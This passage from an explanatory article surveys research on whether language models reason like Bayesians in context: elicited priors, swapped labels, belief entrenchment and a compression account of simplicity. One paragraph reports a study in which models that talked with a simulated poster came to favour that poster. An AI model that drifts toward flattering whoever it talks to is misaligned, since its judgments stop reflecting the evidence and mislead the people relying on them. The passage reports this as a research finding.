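A simpler explanation, though, is that the model repeats the observed frequency, which would also push the chain to the extremes. After ten heads in a row, it would answer 100%, so the next ten flips would all be heads and the chain would stay there. The method requires answers to be random draws from the posterior. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) re-examines the same task to distinguish models that answer this way from models that answer deterministically.

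Zhu and Griffiths partly checked their method on a different task, in which GPT-4 judged how strongly a protein affects a gene. They put the elicited prior into a Bayesian model and compared its predictions with new judgments by GPT-4. The correlation was 0.86 when the protein could only activate the gene (0.85 with a uniform prior) and 0.79 when it could only suppress it (0.72 with a uniform prior). The elicited prior helped only a little, and in the second case its typical error was slightly larger than the uniform prior's.

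### Labels that contradict their usual meaning

The examples in a prompt can also contradict what a model has learned about words. Suppose a prompt labels cheerful film reviews "negative" and hostile ones "positive". A Bayesian reader would compare the hypothesis that the labels are swapped with the hypothesis that they have their usual meanings but some are mistakes. If she starts with odds of a million to one against swapping and expects 5% of labels to be wrong, each example multiplies the odds in favour of swapping by 19, so swapping becomes the more likely hypothesis after five examples. If she expects 30% to be wrong, it takes 17. If she starts by giving swapping zero probability, no number of examples will persuade her.

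In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues tested language models on prompts whose examples had swapped labels. Small models largely ignored the swap and kept to the labels' usual meanings, while large ones could follow the examples. Instruction tuning improved the models' ability to learn arbitrary labels, but it strengthened their reliance on the usual meanings even more. Large models have presumably learned the usual meanings at least as well as small ones, so their flexibility isn't obviously due to a weaker prior. They may give more weight to the possibility that a prompt redefines its terms.

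Conversation can also distort how models update on evidence. Samanta and colleagues had models predict how an online community would judge someone who had posted about a personal conflict. Models that discussed the conflict with a simulated version of the poster favoured the poster more than models that only read the same evidence did.

*Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a general measure of resistance to evidence in written reasoning. A Bayesian's expected posterior equals her prior, so her starting belief alone should not predict which way her belief will change. The score comes from a straight-line fit that predicts the change in a model's belief from its starting belief. If models that lean towards a claim tend to lean further after reasoning about it, the slope is positive, a sign of what the paper calls belief entrenchment.

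### Does next-word training reward simple explanations?

*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason why in-context learning might favour simple explanations even when nobody asks for them. The paper starts from prequential coding, a way to compress data. The sender and receiver share a learner, which predicts each item from the items before it, and the sender transmits only the bits needed to correct the learner's predictions. The code length is the learner's total log loss. With Laplace's rule as the learner, a sequence of 100 green stones takes 6.7 bits to send.

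The sender never has to describe the pattern itself, because the receiver's copy of the learner finds it in the data. A complicated pattern usually takes more data to find, and the early mistakes lengthen the code. The total therefore penalises both poor fit and complexity. It also limits the Kolmogorov complexity K of the data:

K(data) ≤ total log loss + K(learner), up to a constant

Training a model to predict the next item minimises exactly this total loss, averaged over many datasets. Elmoznino and colleagues conclude that this training rewards the model for finding simple explanations of whatever is in its context. Using many datasets matters because a learner trained on a single dataset could store it in its parameters, which would only move the complexity into the second term.

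To test this, they trained a second model of the same design to reproduce the label of an example already in the prompt, instead of predicting the label of a new one. Both models had to condense the examples into a short summary first, so neither could just copy the label. Given a few noisy points from a straight line or a cubic curve, the second model fitted the noise with overly complicated curves, while the ordinary model stayed closer to the true line or curve. With many points, they did equally well.

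What counts as simple still depends on the training data, because the Bayesian mixture over the training tasks has the lowest loss. The reward also doesn't guarantee success. Elmoznino and colleagues used the game Mastermind, in which a player infers a hidden code (here eight digits from 1 to 6) from partial information about guesses. A small transformer trained on many such games did better after a few guesses than a network trained from scratch on the current game by gradient descent, but worse after many. The transformer underfitted, meaning it didn't use all the information in the examples. They suggest this is because a transformer has to process its prompt in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, while gradient descent can keep working on the same examples. On Mastermind, a standard transformer did much better than the other designs they tried, but on sequences meant to resemble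 language, a newer kind of recurrent network overtook it.

GPT-4, given a description of Mastermind and examples in its prompt, did far worse than the small models trained on the game. It even did worse than a rule that ignored the guesses and predicted each answer as often as it had appeared in the prompt.
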